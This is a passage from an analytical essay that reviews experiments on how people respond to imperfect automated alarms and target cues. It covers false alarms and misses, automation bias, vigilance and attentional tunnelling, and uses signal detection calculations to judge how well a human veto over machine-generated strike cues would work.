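Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, set out to fix this weakness. The study appeared in a journal the following year and has become the usual reference for the claim that false alarms do more harm than misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. A quarter of the students worked unaided, and a quarter had a perfect alarm. The third group's alarm caught all 40 faults but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults. Both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

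The false alarms reduced compliance, but the misses did not. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms accepted 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alarm. Students with the miss-prone alarm accepted every true alarm and responded in 0.37 seconds.

Both false alarms and misses reduced reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well the students tracked the target before anything had happened in a trial, when a student who trusted the alarm's silence could ignore the gauge. The average tracking error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone alarm and 182 with the miss-prone one, a difference that could be due to chance. The other two groups had much lower errors, between about 100 and 130. So misses affected only reliance, while false alarms affected both compliance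 and reliance.

At least one later summary seems to reverse this result. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton write that miss-prone automation "only affected compliance", whereas the abstract by Dixon and colleagues refers to reliance. The two accounts agree, because Zuniga and colleagues also swap the definitions, using "compliance" for agreeing with software that reports no tumour, which Meyer calls reliance. But anyone who reads their sentence with Meyer's definitions in mind will conclude that misses make people doubt cues, an effect the experiment showed no sign of.

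The acceptance rates can also be read as veto rates, which gives the false-alarm group a catch rate of 65% and a wrongful veto rate of 7%. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, this corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9 on the cued trials. With 40 true alarms and 32 false ones, and equal stakes, someone with that d′ would do best with a catch rate of about 79% and a wrongful veto rate of about 15%. On average, then, these students vetoed too little, even though nearly half of their alarms were false. This led to only about one extra mistake in 72 alarms. The false alarms clearly slowed the students down, but it is odd to say they stopped listening to the alarm, since they still trusted it slightly too much.

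### Why false alarms might spread distrust

One explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily. They can look and see that nothing is wrong, while a miss may come to light much later or never. Dixon and colleagues thought that false alarms, being more noticeable, might lower people's opinion of the whole machine. They also pointed out that their false-alarm group heard far more alarms than any other group (72, compared with 8 in the miss-prone group), and that the interruptions alone might have hurt the tracking.

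Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether the effect holds when both errors are equally visible. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of nine digits and decided whether a 3 was among them. Before each picture they saw either a red "threat" cue or a green "no threat" cue, and after each answer they learned whether they had been right. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten. In two of the groups, 90% of the green cues were right, while the red cues were right 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. In the other two groups, 90% of the red cues were right, and the green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. Since half of the pictures contained a 3, these figures imply false-alarm rates of 31% and 5% in the first pair of groups, and miss rates of 31% and 5% in the second.

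More misses had no detectable effect on how much people followed the red cues, but more false alarms had a large effect on how much they trusted the green ones, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in reliance between participants. When the machine's red cues were right 75% of the time, people made no measurable use of its green cues, although nine in ten of those were correct. Each comparison involved only 30 people, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a slight effect of misses on compliance. Still, the asymmetry appeared even though there were no silent errors for anyone to overlook, which counts against the simple version of the visibility explanation.

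Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm. If so, they would stop trusting "no threat" cues as soon as they had any reason to doubt the machine. This asymmetry may not hold for an operator choosing strikes, who has reason to fear false alarms because a wrong strike can kill bystanders. Some errors may also be easier to notice than others. Everyone on a base knows when the defences have missed a drone, but an analyst can spend months without learning that an approved strike hit the wrong people.

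In the same experiment, people in all four groups did worse with the cues than the machine would have done alone, which is a reason for caution about human checks in general. The weaker machines had a d′ of 1.93, and people using them reached between 1.4 and 1.7. The better machines had a d′ of 3.03, and people using them reached no more than 2.4. People gave the cues too little weight and lost points as a result.

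### Experiments in which false alarms did little harm

Zuniga and colleagues found a quite different result. Sixty students steered a drill in a simulated mine and listened for a tone signalling that a cart, hidden in another window, was ready. The four versions of the tone were equally sensitive (d′ = 2.32). The strictest sounded for 67% of ready carts and had a false-alarm rate of 3%, while the most lenient sounded for 91% and had a rate of 15%. Students responded to about 97% of the tones in every version and checked the cart unprompted about equally often, so neither kind of error seemed to affect their behavior.

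"Responding" here meant opening the other window to look, which briefly interrupted the drilling. The students could still decide that the cart wasn't ready. The tones were also right more often than not in every group. The experiment therefore shows that people keep looking when it takes little time, which is encouraging for any veto that depends on somebody looking. It provides no evidence about whether they would have believed the tone if they couldn't check.

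Wickens and Colcombe even found an advantage in a lower alert threshold. Twelve student pilots monitored a display of nearby air traffic with an alert that made as many false alarms as misses, and twelve others used one that made four false alarms for every miss. The second group was far better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89, although the two alerts were about equally sensitive. The second group also flew more accurately. The cry-wolf effect appeared only as a delay of about a second in some conditions.

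Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the improvement, and they were comparing two separate experiments with different pilots. The lack of distrust is less surprising given the counts. In the simplest version of the alert, changing the threshold raised false alarms from 10 to 16 and cut misses from 10 to 4, while the share of alerts that were right fell only from 78% to 72%. A rational pilot would hardly have changed their response to an alert, and would have had much better reason to trust the absence of one. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to settings where most alerts are false.

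The harm may also depend on a mismatch between person and machine. Someone who readily reports targets might trust a machine that does the same and distrust a stricter one. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tested this in a simulated baggage-screening task. They used points to push participants toward a lenient, neutral or strict criterion, and gave some of them an aid prone to false alarms or to misses. People showed no preference for an aid that shared their bias. Overall, false alarms did not harm speed or accuracy more than misses did. The one difference was that people with the miss-prone aid responded faster when a target was present, as the cry-wolf effect would predict.

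People can also respond to the same machine in opposite ways, which an average may not show. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students a simulated surveillance drone with an aid whose alarms were right 70% of the time. They distinguish blind compliance (following an alarm without checking) from verified compliance (checking first). Blind compliance rose from 29% of alarms in the first quarter of the session to 54% in the last. This average rise is the reverse of the cry-wolf effect, but few individuals fit the pattern. By the end, about 15 people were blindly following nearly every alarm, and about 15 were blindly following almost none. A veto can come only from someone who checks or ignores the alarm, so two operators with the same software, training and run of false alarms could give very different protection.

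### False cues in radar and X-ray images

The tasks so far are quite different from judging a box on an image. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) used a more similar task. Twelve observers looked for a Scud missile launcher in radar images that the US Air Force had collected over Florida. Every image contained the launcher and two other vehicles, and half of the 360 images had four cue boxes each. Overall, the boxes made people more confident but not faster or more accurate. When all four boxes were false alarms, people did worse than with no boxes.

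See and colleagues also report an earlier Air Force result that gives a rough idea of how many false alarms people can tolerate before cueing stops helping. In 1986, Jauer and colleagues found that operators designated the right target with a probability of 0.67 unaided. With automatic cueing, the probability was 0.93 with no false alarms, 0.90 with one per image, and 0.67 with three, the same as without cueing. These figures aren't enough to tell whether the operators had stopped believing the cues or had believed the wrong ones, which are opposite failures for a veto. Wickens and Colcombe support the first explanation, citing a 2003 study of cued target acquisition by Maltz and Shinar as evidence that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore automated advice.

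The best evidence that trained people can separate good cues from bad ones comes from a study of professional airport security screeners. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. The screeners searched X-ray images of cabin bags for bombs, guns and knives, while a simulated explosives detector drew red frames around suspicious areas. The detector framed 48 of the 64 bombs and drew 32 false frames, so 60% of its frames were correct.

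The three groups differed in where the false frames appeared. One group saw them only on harmless bags. Another saw only miscues, where the frame marked a harmless item while a gun or knife was elsewhere in the same bag. For the third group, half the false frames were of each kind.

Screeners in every group accepted correct frames far more often than false ones, and the type of false frame did not affect how often they accepted correct ones. They found between 90% and 93% of the bombs. The detector had framed only 75%, so they must have found most of the rest themselves. These screeners used their veto well. They had the training and certification that European rules require, and trained screeners are good at recognising bombs in X-ray images, so they could check each frame against their own judgement.

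Screeners who saw miscues, where the red frame marked the wrong item in a bag that held a knife, had a miss rate for knives about eight percentage points higher than screeners whose false frames were all on harmless bags. A screener could correctly reject the frame and still pass a bag with a knife in it. In targeting, an analyst could similarly veto a box on a tractor and overlook the launcher in the next field. A review that checked only whether the veto was right would not catch the overlooked launcher.

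This experiment is a limited test of the cry-wolf effect. Every group saw the same number of false frames, so we don't know how the screeners would have treated a detector with very few. About a quarter of the bags contained a weapon or a bomb. At real checkpoints that share is extremely low, and airports raise it to between 2% and 4% by inserting artificial threats. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, a much smaller share of a detector's frames would be correct there.

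### More vetoes, but which ones?

An operator who begins to veto more after a week of frequent false alarms may be demanding stronger evidence before approving anything, or may have become better at recognising false cues.

The table below shows the difference for the machine that gives 180 correct cues and 80 false alarms. The first row is the best veto-holder from the earlier calculation, with a d′ of 1.5. In the second row, the same person has the same evidence but has moved their cutoff from −0.54 to 0. In the third, they have better evidence, perhaps from a second sensor, which raises their d′ to 2.5, and they veto correct cues as rarely as in the first row.

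| | Catch rate | Wrongful veto rate | False alarms vetoed, of 80 | Correct cues vetoed, of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 58% | 10% | 47 | 18 |
| Stricter criterion | 77% | 23% | 62 | 41 |
| Better discrimination | 89% | 10% | 71 | 18 |

The stricter criterion adds about 38 vetoes, of which 15 stop a false alarm and 23 block a real target. An army that counted vetoes, or even false alarms stopped, would record an improvement in both rows. To tell them apart it needs both rates. If z(x) is the point on the standard bell curve below which a share x lies, then

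d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful veto rate)

cutoff = [z(catch rate) + z(wrongful veto rate)] ÷ 2

A rise in the cutoff with no change in d′ is a change in caution, which the odds or the stakes may still justify.

Frequent false alarms can also make discrimination worse. In the experiment with the hard-to-read gauge, students working unaided told faults from normal readings with a d′ of 3.03, compared with 2.04 for students with the false-alarm-prone alarm. Dixon and colleagues found no significant difference in criterion between the groups. The students with the alarm did worse even though they had the same gauge, the same 30 seconds and an alarm that caught every fault. An operator affected this way would let through more false alarms and veto more real targets than the same operator would if false alarms were rarer.

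All of this assumes that distrusting a cue leads to a veto, but whether it does depends on the form of the veto. In these experiments, ignoring an alarm in effect rejected it. The same is true under an approval veto, but under an override veto, ignoring a cue leads to a strike. The drone pilots who had heard too many false alarms took 16 seconds to look at their gauges. If an operator took as long to look at a fire cue, and the weapon allowed ten seconds to intervene, false alarms would lead to strikes just as they would with an operator who trusted the machine completely. None of these experiments used an alarm that would act by itself if the person did nothing.

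## Do people check a cue less as it becomes more reliable?

A rational veto-holder checks a cue less as it becomes more reliable. In the earlier calculation, cutting the machine's false alarms from 80 to 8 lowered the best catch rate at equal stakes from 58% to 9%. Research on real people seems to conflict. Reviews of automation bias describe people who stop checking a dependable machine and let its errors through, while signal detection experiments describe people who keep second-guessing such a machine and would be right more often if they followed it. The same person can do both, because overall accuracy and catch rate are different quantities. Few studies have measured both accuracy and catch rate.

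### People who would do better to copy the aid

Bartlett and McCarley tested how well people use a good aid in three experiments published in 2017, with 113 participants in total. Participants looked at images made of blue and orange dots and said which colour there was more of. The split was about 52 to 48. In some blocks, an aid gave its answer first. Participants knew it was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every image whether their own answer had been right.

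Participants were right about 84% of the time working alone and about 90% of the time with the aid. But anyone who had always repeated the aid's answer would have scored 93%, and a person of average ability who used the optimal criterion after each cue would have scored about 95%.

Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with the predictions of seven rules for combining two judgments. Five of the rules predicted better performance than the participants achieved, including the rule of always following the more sensitive of the two, person or aid. The closest match was a rule under which a person who disagrees with the aid defers to it 93% of the time, which is how often the aid is right. Only the rule of settling each disagreement with a coin toss predicted worse performance than the participants achieved.

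Telling people how strong the aid's evidence was made no measurable difference to how much they gained from the aid. In the first and third experiments, the aid displayed this strength as a number alongside its choice of colour, while in the second it showed only the colour. Awarding five points for each right answer and deducting five for each wrong one did not help either.

Judging dots is very different from judging vehicles, but a more realistic task produced a worse result. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants looked for knives in X-ray images of bags, again with a 93%-reliable aid. Their performance came closest to the coin-toss rule. This held when the researchers changed how common the knives were and whether the aid's answer came before or after the image.

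McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported that pairs of people combined their judgments much more efficiently than a person and a machine did.

### The sluggish criterion

The most common explanation is that people shift their criterion too little after a cue. In the dot experiments, participants shifted it about half as far as they should have. After the aid answered "orange", their average criterion was −0.54 on the scale used earlier, when the optimal value was −1.19. After "blue", it was +0.60, when the optimal value was +1.19.

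Bartlett and McCarley connect this with an older finding they call "sluggish beta". In detection tasks without any machine, people also adjust too little when signals become rarer or when one kind of error becomes more serious. On this account, a general reluctance to let background odds outweigh what one sees can explain why people underuse an aid, without assuming that they especially dislike machines.

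People may instead defer to the aid completely on some trials and ignore it on the others, which would fit the same data about equally well. The difference matters for a veto. Someone with a sluggish criterion overrules the machine when their own evidence is strong, so their refusals fall mainly on bad cues, but someone who defers only on some trials is as likely to give way when sure as when unsure. Under this second explanation, participants' fitted rates of deference were spread almost evenly from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley thought this implausible and preferred the sluggish criterion.

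Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tried to distinguish people shifting their criterion in response to a cue from people deferring to it outright. Their participants judged noisy numerical readings as signal or noise, and the readings were noisier for some participants than for others. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which a person randomly chooses one of these two strategies on each trial. If that is right, some vetoes reflect a judgment about the evidence, but on other trials the person makes no judgment.

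### What happens when the aid gets better

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's ability to tell signal from noise, but the 60% aid did not. As the aids became more reliable, people fell further short of the best performance each aid made possible. They came closest with the 60% aid because they rightly gave its advice little weight.

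Moving the criterion too little produces this pattern. The table compares a hypothetical person with d′ = 1.5, who always moves the criterion half as far as they should, with a veto-holder of the same ability who sets it optimally. "Mistakes" are wrong cues approved plus right cues refused, with both treated as equally serious.

| Share of cues that are right | Catch rate, best criterion | Catch rate, halfway | Mistakes per 1,000 cues, best criterion | Mistakes per 1,000 cues, halfway |
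|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 73% | 219 | 221 |
| 85% | 34% | 57% | 123 | 143 |
| 96% | 9% | 38% | 39 | 59 |

Moving only halfway leads to two extra mistakes in 1,000 with the weakest machine and 20 with the strongest. The person is underusing the strongest machine, because they would do better to approve everything, which would lead to 40 mistakes. But their catch rate has fallen from 73% to 38%, so they now let through most of the machine's errors. An investigator who looked only at the wrong cues would conclude that the person had become too trusting.

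A falling catch rate doesn't by itself mean more wrongful strikes. The number of wrong cues approved still falls from 108 to 25 per 1,000, because a better machine produces fewer wrong cues.

The halfway assumption is a simplification, since nobody has established that people move the same fraction of the distance at every level of reliability. The newest test suggests that they may fall further short as reliability rises. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues found that their 127 participants were furthest from the optimum with the most reliable aid, and that they also fell well short when the task was hardest. Difficulty matters because the formula for the cutoff divides by the person's d′, so people with poor evidence of their own ought to move furthest toward the machine, but apparently they don't.

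### Where the evidence of over-trust comes from

Much of the research on over-trust began with studies of people doing several tasks at once. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* is an early and influential study of how people monitor automation. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people using the system with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions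 it had missed. The effect did not appear when monitoring was their only task.

The experiment compared machines of constant reliability with machines of variable reliability, and the constant group included machines that were consistently poor. It therefore did not directly test whether reliable machines make people careless, although it is often remembered as showing that they do. It also measured how people responded to the machine's misses, which a veto cannot correct.

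Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, questioned whether people over-trust automation only when they have competing tasks. They searched nine databases for studies in which people could do the task by hand and could check the machine's answer. Of 890 papers, 40 qualified, and only six came from health care. They also found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis in which checking the machine took a lot of mental work. They suspected that cognitive load caused the bias, whether it came from a second task or from the difficulty of checking.

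This makes the bias more relevant to someone approving strikes, who may have one screen and one question but no easy way to check the answer. But the evidence is uneven. Lyell and Coiera found that studies reported automation bias in very different ways, and few had tested whether people made errors at a significantly higher rate with the machine than without it.

A later experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, did make that comparison, and its results did not support the load explanation. Participants prescribed medicines with software that gave alerts about prescribing errors. They acted on 52% to 66% of the clinically incorrect alerts, depending on the conditions, so they caught between a third and a half of them. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. Neither interruptions nor more complex cases changed the amount of bias, though the researchers had expected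 them to.

None of this shows that people let through more errors from a machine because it is more reliable. A test of that has to vary reliability and look separately at the trials on which the machine is wrong. *Automated decision aids* (2023) did this with a simulated air traffic control task, in which people judged whether two aircraft would come too close together. The aids were right 75% or 95% of the time. People made more errors with wrong advice than with no advice, and fewer with right advice. The 95% aid affected their choices more than the 75% aid did.

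The researchers also fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for each possible answer until one reaches a threshold. With the 75% aid, the advice mainly influenced how people processed what they saw. With the 95% aid, people treated the advice as evidence for an answer, so they needed less evidence from the display before they agreed with it. The more someone trusted the aid, the more they treated its advice this way.

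When people did overrule wrong advice, they took longer than when they reached the same answer unaided. That delay is most serious for an override veto.

### Rare errors and long watches

As a machine becomes more reliable, its errors also become rarer, and people miss a high proportion of targets that rarely appear. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes this as the low prevalence effect. Radiologists face this problem when reading mammograms because few scans contain a cancer.

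A veto-holder working with a very accurate machine rarely gets a wrong cue. It seems likely that someone who has approved 200 correct boxes will check the next one less thoroughly, but this extends Kunar's finding about rare objects in images to rare mistakes by a machine. It is also partly rational to require stronger evidence before reporting something rare, even though this means missing more cases.

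The effect can work in the opposite direction when targets are so scarce that most cues are wrong, as with the 90%/10% machine and 20 targets in 1,000 objects. If people tend to miss rare things, they will wrongly veto some of that machine's few correct cues.

Psychologists call sustained attention to a display on which little happens "vigilance", and it usually declines with time. The University of Cincinnati's *The Hard Work of Vigilance Can Improve on Cue* describes an experiment that tested whether cues could prevent this decline. Participants watched a mock air traffic display for 40 minutes, looking for aircraft on a collision course. One group had no cues. The other groups received warnings to look, which they knew were 100%, 80% or 40% reliable.

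All the groups started at about the same level. By the end, the group with perfectly reliable cues was detecting the most collisions, followed by the 80% group, the 40% group and the people without cues. Blood flow to the brain, measured throughout, ended in the same order. So reliable cues kept people attentive, at least over 40 minutes, which counts against the idea that a reliable machine must make the person watching it less attentive.

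The study provides little evidence about vetoes, because it measured how many real collisions people found, not how often they dismissed false warnings. The people who stayed most attentive had a machine that never gave a false warning, so they had none to dismiss.

### The same accuracy with very different catch rates

The dot experiments show that overall accuracy reveals little about a veto. If the 93% aid answers "orange" 1,000 times, it is right 930 times and wrong 70 times. We can compare five ways a person with the participants' average unaided ability, a d′ of about 2.2, might use the aid.

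| How the person uses the aid | Catch rate | Wrongful veto rate | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every cue | 0% | 0% | 70 |
| Defers on 93% of trials, otherwise ignores the aid | 6% | 1% | 75 |
| Defers on half of trials, otherwise ignores the aid | 43% | 7% | 104 |
| Uses the average criterion from the experiments (−0.54) | 71% | 5% | 69 |
| Uses the best criterion at equal stakes (−1.19) | 46% | 1% | 49 |

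An operator who approves everything, one who defers 93% of the time and one who uses the sluggish criterion all end up with about 70 mistakes, but they catch 0%, 6% and 71% of wrong strikes, respectively. An army that tested only how often the operator and machine together were right could not tell these operators apart, even though the third stops 50 wrong strikes and the first stops none.

The 71% figure is approximate and probably too high for the group. It describes a person with average ability and an average criterion, who would be right about 93% of the time, while the real participants averaged about 90%. If they also deferred outright on some trials, as the mixture model implies, their catch rate would be lower.

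Even so, the sluggish operator catches more errors than the best one does, but refuses 48 good cues, compared with 11. Researchers call this disuse because their scoring treats wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals as equally bad. If a wrongful approval counted ten times as much as a wrongful refusal, the best cutoff would be −0.13, which would catch 83% of errors. The sluggish operator, with the same cutoff as before, would then be relying on the machine too much. We don't know how people's cutoffs would move under such stakes, though the sluggish pattern suggests they would move too little.

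Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from differences in what the experiments measured. The benchmark experiments measured performance over all trials. The 2017 ones also estimated the criterion after each cue, but a catch rate has to be calculated from it. The prescribing experiment and *Automated decision aids* directly measured how people responded to wrong advice. The flight simulation counted malfunctions that the machine had missed, and the vigilance experiment counted real collisions that people detected, so neither provides a catch rate.

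The uncertainty is greatest for the most reliable machines. Each participant in the 2017 experiments made 100 scored decisions with the aid and would have seen about seven wrong answers, including three or four wrong "orange" cues. Four errors are too few to measure one person's catch rate well. A machine that was right 99.9% of the time would make about one error in 1,000 decisions. These experiments were too short to show whether people checking such a machine would still hold back from relying on it or would have stopped checking.

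### Noticing that a machine has got worse

The participants in the benchmark experiments knew how reliable their aid was, but an operator whose software encounters new weather or a new kind of vehicle may have to work out for themselves that it has become less reliable. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, examined how much worse an aid must get before people notice.

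Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right either 75% or 90% of the time. They learned its normal performance over at least 60 trials. Then, over another 100 trials, they checked its individual answers and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had become less reliable. The aid's accuracy had dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning in some runs and stayed the same in others. Each person completed 12 runs, some with extra false alarms and some with extra misses.

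The curves that Tan and colleagues fitted give the chance that a typical participant had pressed the button by the end of the 100 trials.

| Actual loss of accuracy | Aid that started at 75% | Aid that started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People were slower to suspect a small decline in the more reliable aid. The 90% aid had to lose 4.6 points before there was an even chance that a person would report the decline by the end, while the 75% aid had to lose only 2.5. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record leads people to treat early errors as bad luck.

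The first row of the table complicates this, because people also raised far fewer false complaints about the better aid. If we treat a report as a detection and compare the 5-point loss with no loss, d′ is about 1.5 for the 90% aid and 1.0 for the 75% aid. So participants could tell more easily when the better aid had declined, but they required more evidence before reporting it. Part of the advantage is arithmetical, since a drop from 90% to 85% raises errors per 100 trials by half, from 10 to 15, while a drop from 75% to 70% raises them by a fifth, from 25 to 30.

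Chance makes a drop in reliability hard for anyone to detect. An aid that is right 90% of the time will often make 7 or 13 errors in 100 trials even if its reliability hasn't changed. After 20 trials, only about 14% of people had reported a 10-point drop from either starting level, and it took around 40 trials for half of them to report it. By then, an aid that had fallen from 90% to 80% would have made about eight errors instead of the expected four.

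People also differed widely in how readily they complained. With the 90% aid and a 5-point loss, the model predicts a 16% chance of a report from someone one standard deviation below average in readiness to complain, and an 89% chance from someone one standard deviation above.

These participants had advantages an operator may lack. They knew a decline was possible, they had a button for reporting it, and they could see the scratches. An analyst who seldom learns which approved strikes were wrong has far fewer errors from which to notice a decline.

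An operator who doesn't notice that a machine has become less reliable may veto too few of its false alarms. Suppose an operator with d′ = 1.5 has settled on the best criterion, at equal stakes, for a machine whose cues are right 90% of the time. They catch 24% of its false alarms. If the machine's accuracy falls to 80% and the operator doesn't notice, they still catch 24%, although the best rate is now 43%. Wrongful strikes double from 76 to about 152 per 1,000 cues.

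## What do people overlook when a cue directs their eyes?

In the calculations so far, the veto-holder had a fixed amount of evidence to weigh against the cue. But a cue that marks a location also changes which evidence people collect, because it draws their eyes to one spot and away from the rest of the scene. Psychologists call this attentional narrowing, or tunnelling. It can lead to inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere.

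### Where the saved seconds come from

A simple model of search, which Warden, Wickens and colleagues use in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, shows what a location cue does before anyone makes a decision. Someone looking for one object among n similar ones checks them one at a time, and on average finds the right one about halfway through:

search time = a + (n × T) ÷ 2

T is the time it takes to check and dismiss one object, and a is the time it takes to confirm the target and respond. A perfect cue leaves only one object to check, so the search time falls to a + T. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, people searched for objects around a room, and one type of cue cut the average time from 10 seconds to 5. Warden and colleagues calculate that a was 4.6 seconds and T was 0.33 seconds.

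By those figures, an unaided searcher checked about 16 objects before responding, while a cued searcher checked one. The cued searcher saved five seconds by not looking at the other objects. That does no harm if only the target matters, but the cued searcher learns much less about what else is in the room.

A cue can also change how widely people spread their attention. In a Colorado State University dissertation, *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) gives the example of a helicopter crew that scans a large area for a lost hiker until someone spots a backpack, and then concentrates on the ground around it. A precise cue should narrow attention in the same way, while a cue that gives only a general direction should leave it broader.

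### A nuclear device beside a tank

The best-known military experiments on this question come from the University of Illinois. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested eight civilians and eight people from the Army's officer training programme and the National Guard. Participants sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on the walls and wore glasses that simulated a helmet display. They played scouts looking for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines.

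Each search normally contained one target. An arrow pointed toward all of the tanks and half of the mines, and a lock-on symbol appeared once the target was in view. The soldiers and the other mines had no cue. The cues were never wrong. People found cued mines much faster than uncued ones, though they eventually found nearly all of both.

In one search out of ten, the terrain also contained a nuclear device within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The device never had a cue. Participants knew that reporting it took priority over everything else, and the researchers gave it a higher contrast with the background than the other targets had. Even so, participants found it only 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier and 53% when it was near a cued tank.

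The 28% probably reflects how rare the device was rather than any effect of the cues, because people found almost all of the tanks and soldiers, which they expected to see. The extra 19 points are harder to interpret, because tanks always had cues and soldiers never did. Participants also took longer to find the soldiers, which gave them more time to come across the device. Each search ended when they reported one object, so they may have missed the device beside the tank because they had already stopped looking, not because of tunnelling during the search. The result would be the same for anyone relying on them to notice the device.

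Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, tested cues that were either 100% or 75% reliable. Sixteen military personnel searched for camouflaged targets while also matching the terrain to what they knew of it. Half steered through the landscape, and the other half watched a route someone else had steered. The cues again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. But people noticed more of the unexpected targets beside a cued object when the cues were 75% reliable.

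This gives a second reason to expect fewer vetoes as a machine improves. The first is that a better record rationally calls for stronger evidence against a cue. If Yeh and Wickens are right, a real operator will also see less of the scene that could provide that evidence. This second effect isn't a rational adjustment to the odds, because a detector's record at finding tanks isn't evidence about what is standing next to them.

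### Following a cue to the wrong object

Yeh and colleagues could not test whether a wrong cue would lead people away from the true target, which they call the "garden path", because their cues were always right. Warden and colleagues tested this with 56 people, who searched for one object among 48 in a room. Participants had either no help or one of three cues in a head-mounted display: an arrow pointing to the object, a small map with the object highlighted, or a picture of the object. For one group, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials.

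The arrow and the map, which gave a location, helped more than the picture. But the most effective cue was also the one people most often followed without checking when it was wrong. This may be because an arrow, unlike a picture, gives people nothing to compare with the object they have found, so they have to rely on memory.

An earlier experiment with soldiers, which Warden and colleagues summarise, had a similar result. The cues were 85% reliable and appeared either on a hand-held screen or as an arrow in a helmet display. The arrow helped more than the hand-held cue when it was right, but did more harm when it pointed to something that wasn't a target. The helmet cues also made soldiers less likely to detect uncued, high-priority threats.

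Someone who accepts a wrong cue without examining the object is using a very lenient criterion at the cued location. Overlooking a second threat is a different failure, and it can happen even when the person judges the cued object correctly. For example, the airport screeners rejected false frames well but missed more knives elsewhere in the same bag.

Warden looked for both failures in three experiments, using a wide desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset and a moving virtual-reality scene. Participants searched for a routine target, with or without a cue, and for a less expected, higher-priority target that never had a cue. Some participants saw a single cue, and others saw a dual cue, which combined a general direction with a precise mark. The dual cue helped most with the headset, because its narrow field of view often left the target out of sight.

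People blindly followed wrong cues in these experiments, slightly more with the dual cue. The evidence that cues made them miss the high-priority target was weaker, and Warden describes this effect only as a trend.

### When people expect the thing they might miss

Other recent experiments have had trouble reproducing the effect, possibly because of their designs. For *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a thesis at Flinders University, Nicoll (2024) built a video game in which participants watched a scene and clicked on any threats. The game sometimes cued common threats but never cued a rare type.

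In the first experiment, each participant met the rare threat repeatedly, both with and without cues on the common threats. The cues, which were always right, helped people find the common threats and greatly changed where they directed their attention, but the expected rise in missed rare threats was only a trend. In the second experiment, each participant saw a single rare threat and worked under only one condition. People with cues missed it more often than people without, even when the cues carried no useful information.

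The third experiment repeated the second in virtual reality. Informative cues again made people more likely to miss the rare threat, but people with uninformative cues now performed more like those who had none. The finding for informative cues is therefore better supported than the one for uninformative cues. Nicoll suggests that uninformative cues act as visual clutter and do more harm in some scenes than in others.

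A US Army experiment, *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), found no sign of tunnelling. Forty soldiers guarded a virtual checkpoint. They had to identify each approaching soldier as a friend or an enemy and report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. In different blocks of trials, the approaching soldier had a yellow box, a soft yellow glow or no marking.

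The soldiers reported 87.5% of the civilians in the windows, and the markings made no notable difference to that rate. The researchers thought the test might have been too easy. Civilians could appear in only four windows, they kept moving, and one appeared in about 80% of trials, so the soldiers had good reason to watch for them.

The boxes were also unreliable. At any moment, three or four ordinary civilians in view were boxed by mistake, so only about a fifth to a quarter of the boxes marked the soldier who mattered. The researchers told participants to ignore the false boxes, and acknowledged that these might have reduced trust in the aid. If unreliable cues cause less tunnelling, as Yeh and Wickens found, this experiment was unlikely to produce much of it.

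Expectation explains most of this pattern. The effect was absent when the uncued event was routine, weak when people met it repeatedly and clearer when they met it only once. The nuclear device is an exception, since it appeared in a tenth of searches and people still missed it more often beside a cued tank. Most of the samples were small, so some of the trends could be real effects that the experiments couldn't confirm.

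### Looking without noticing

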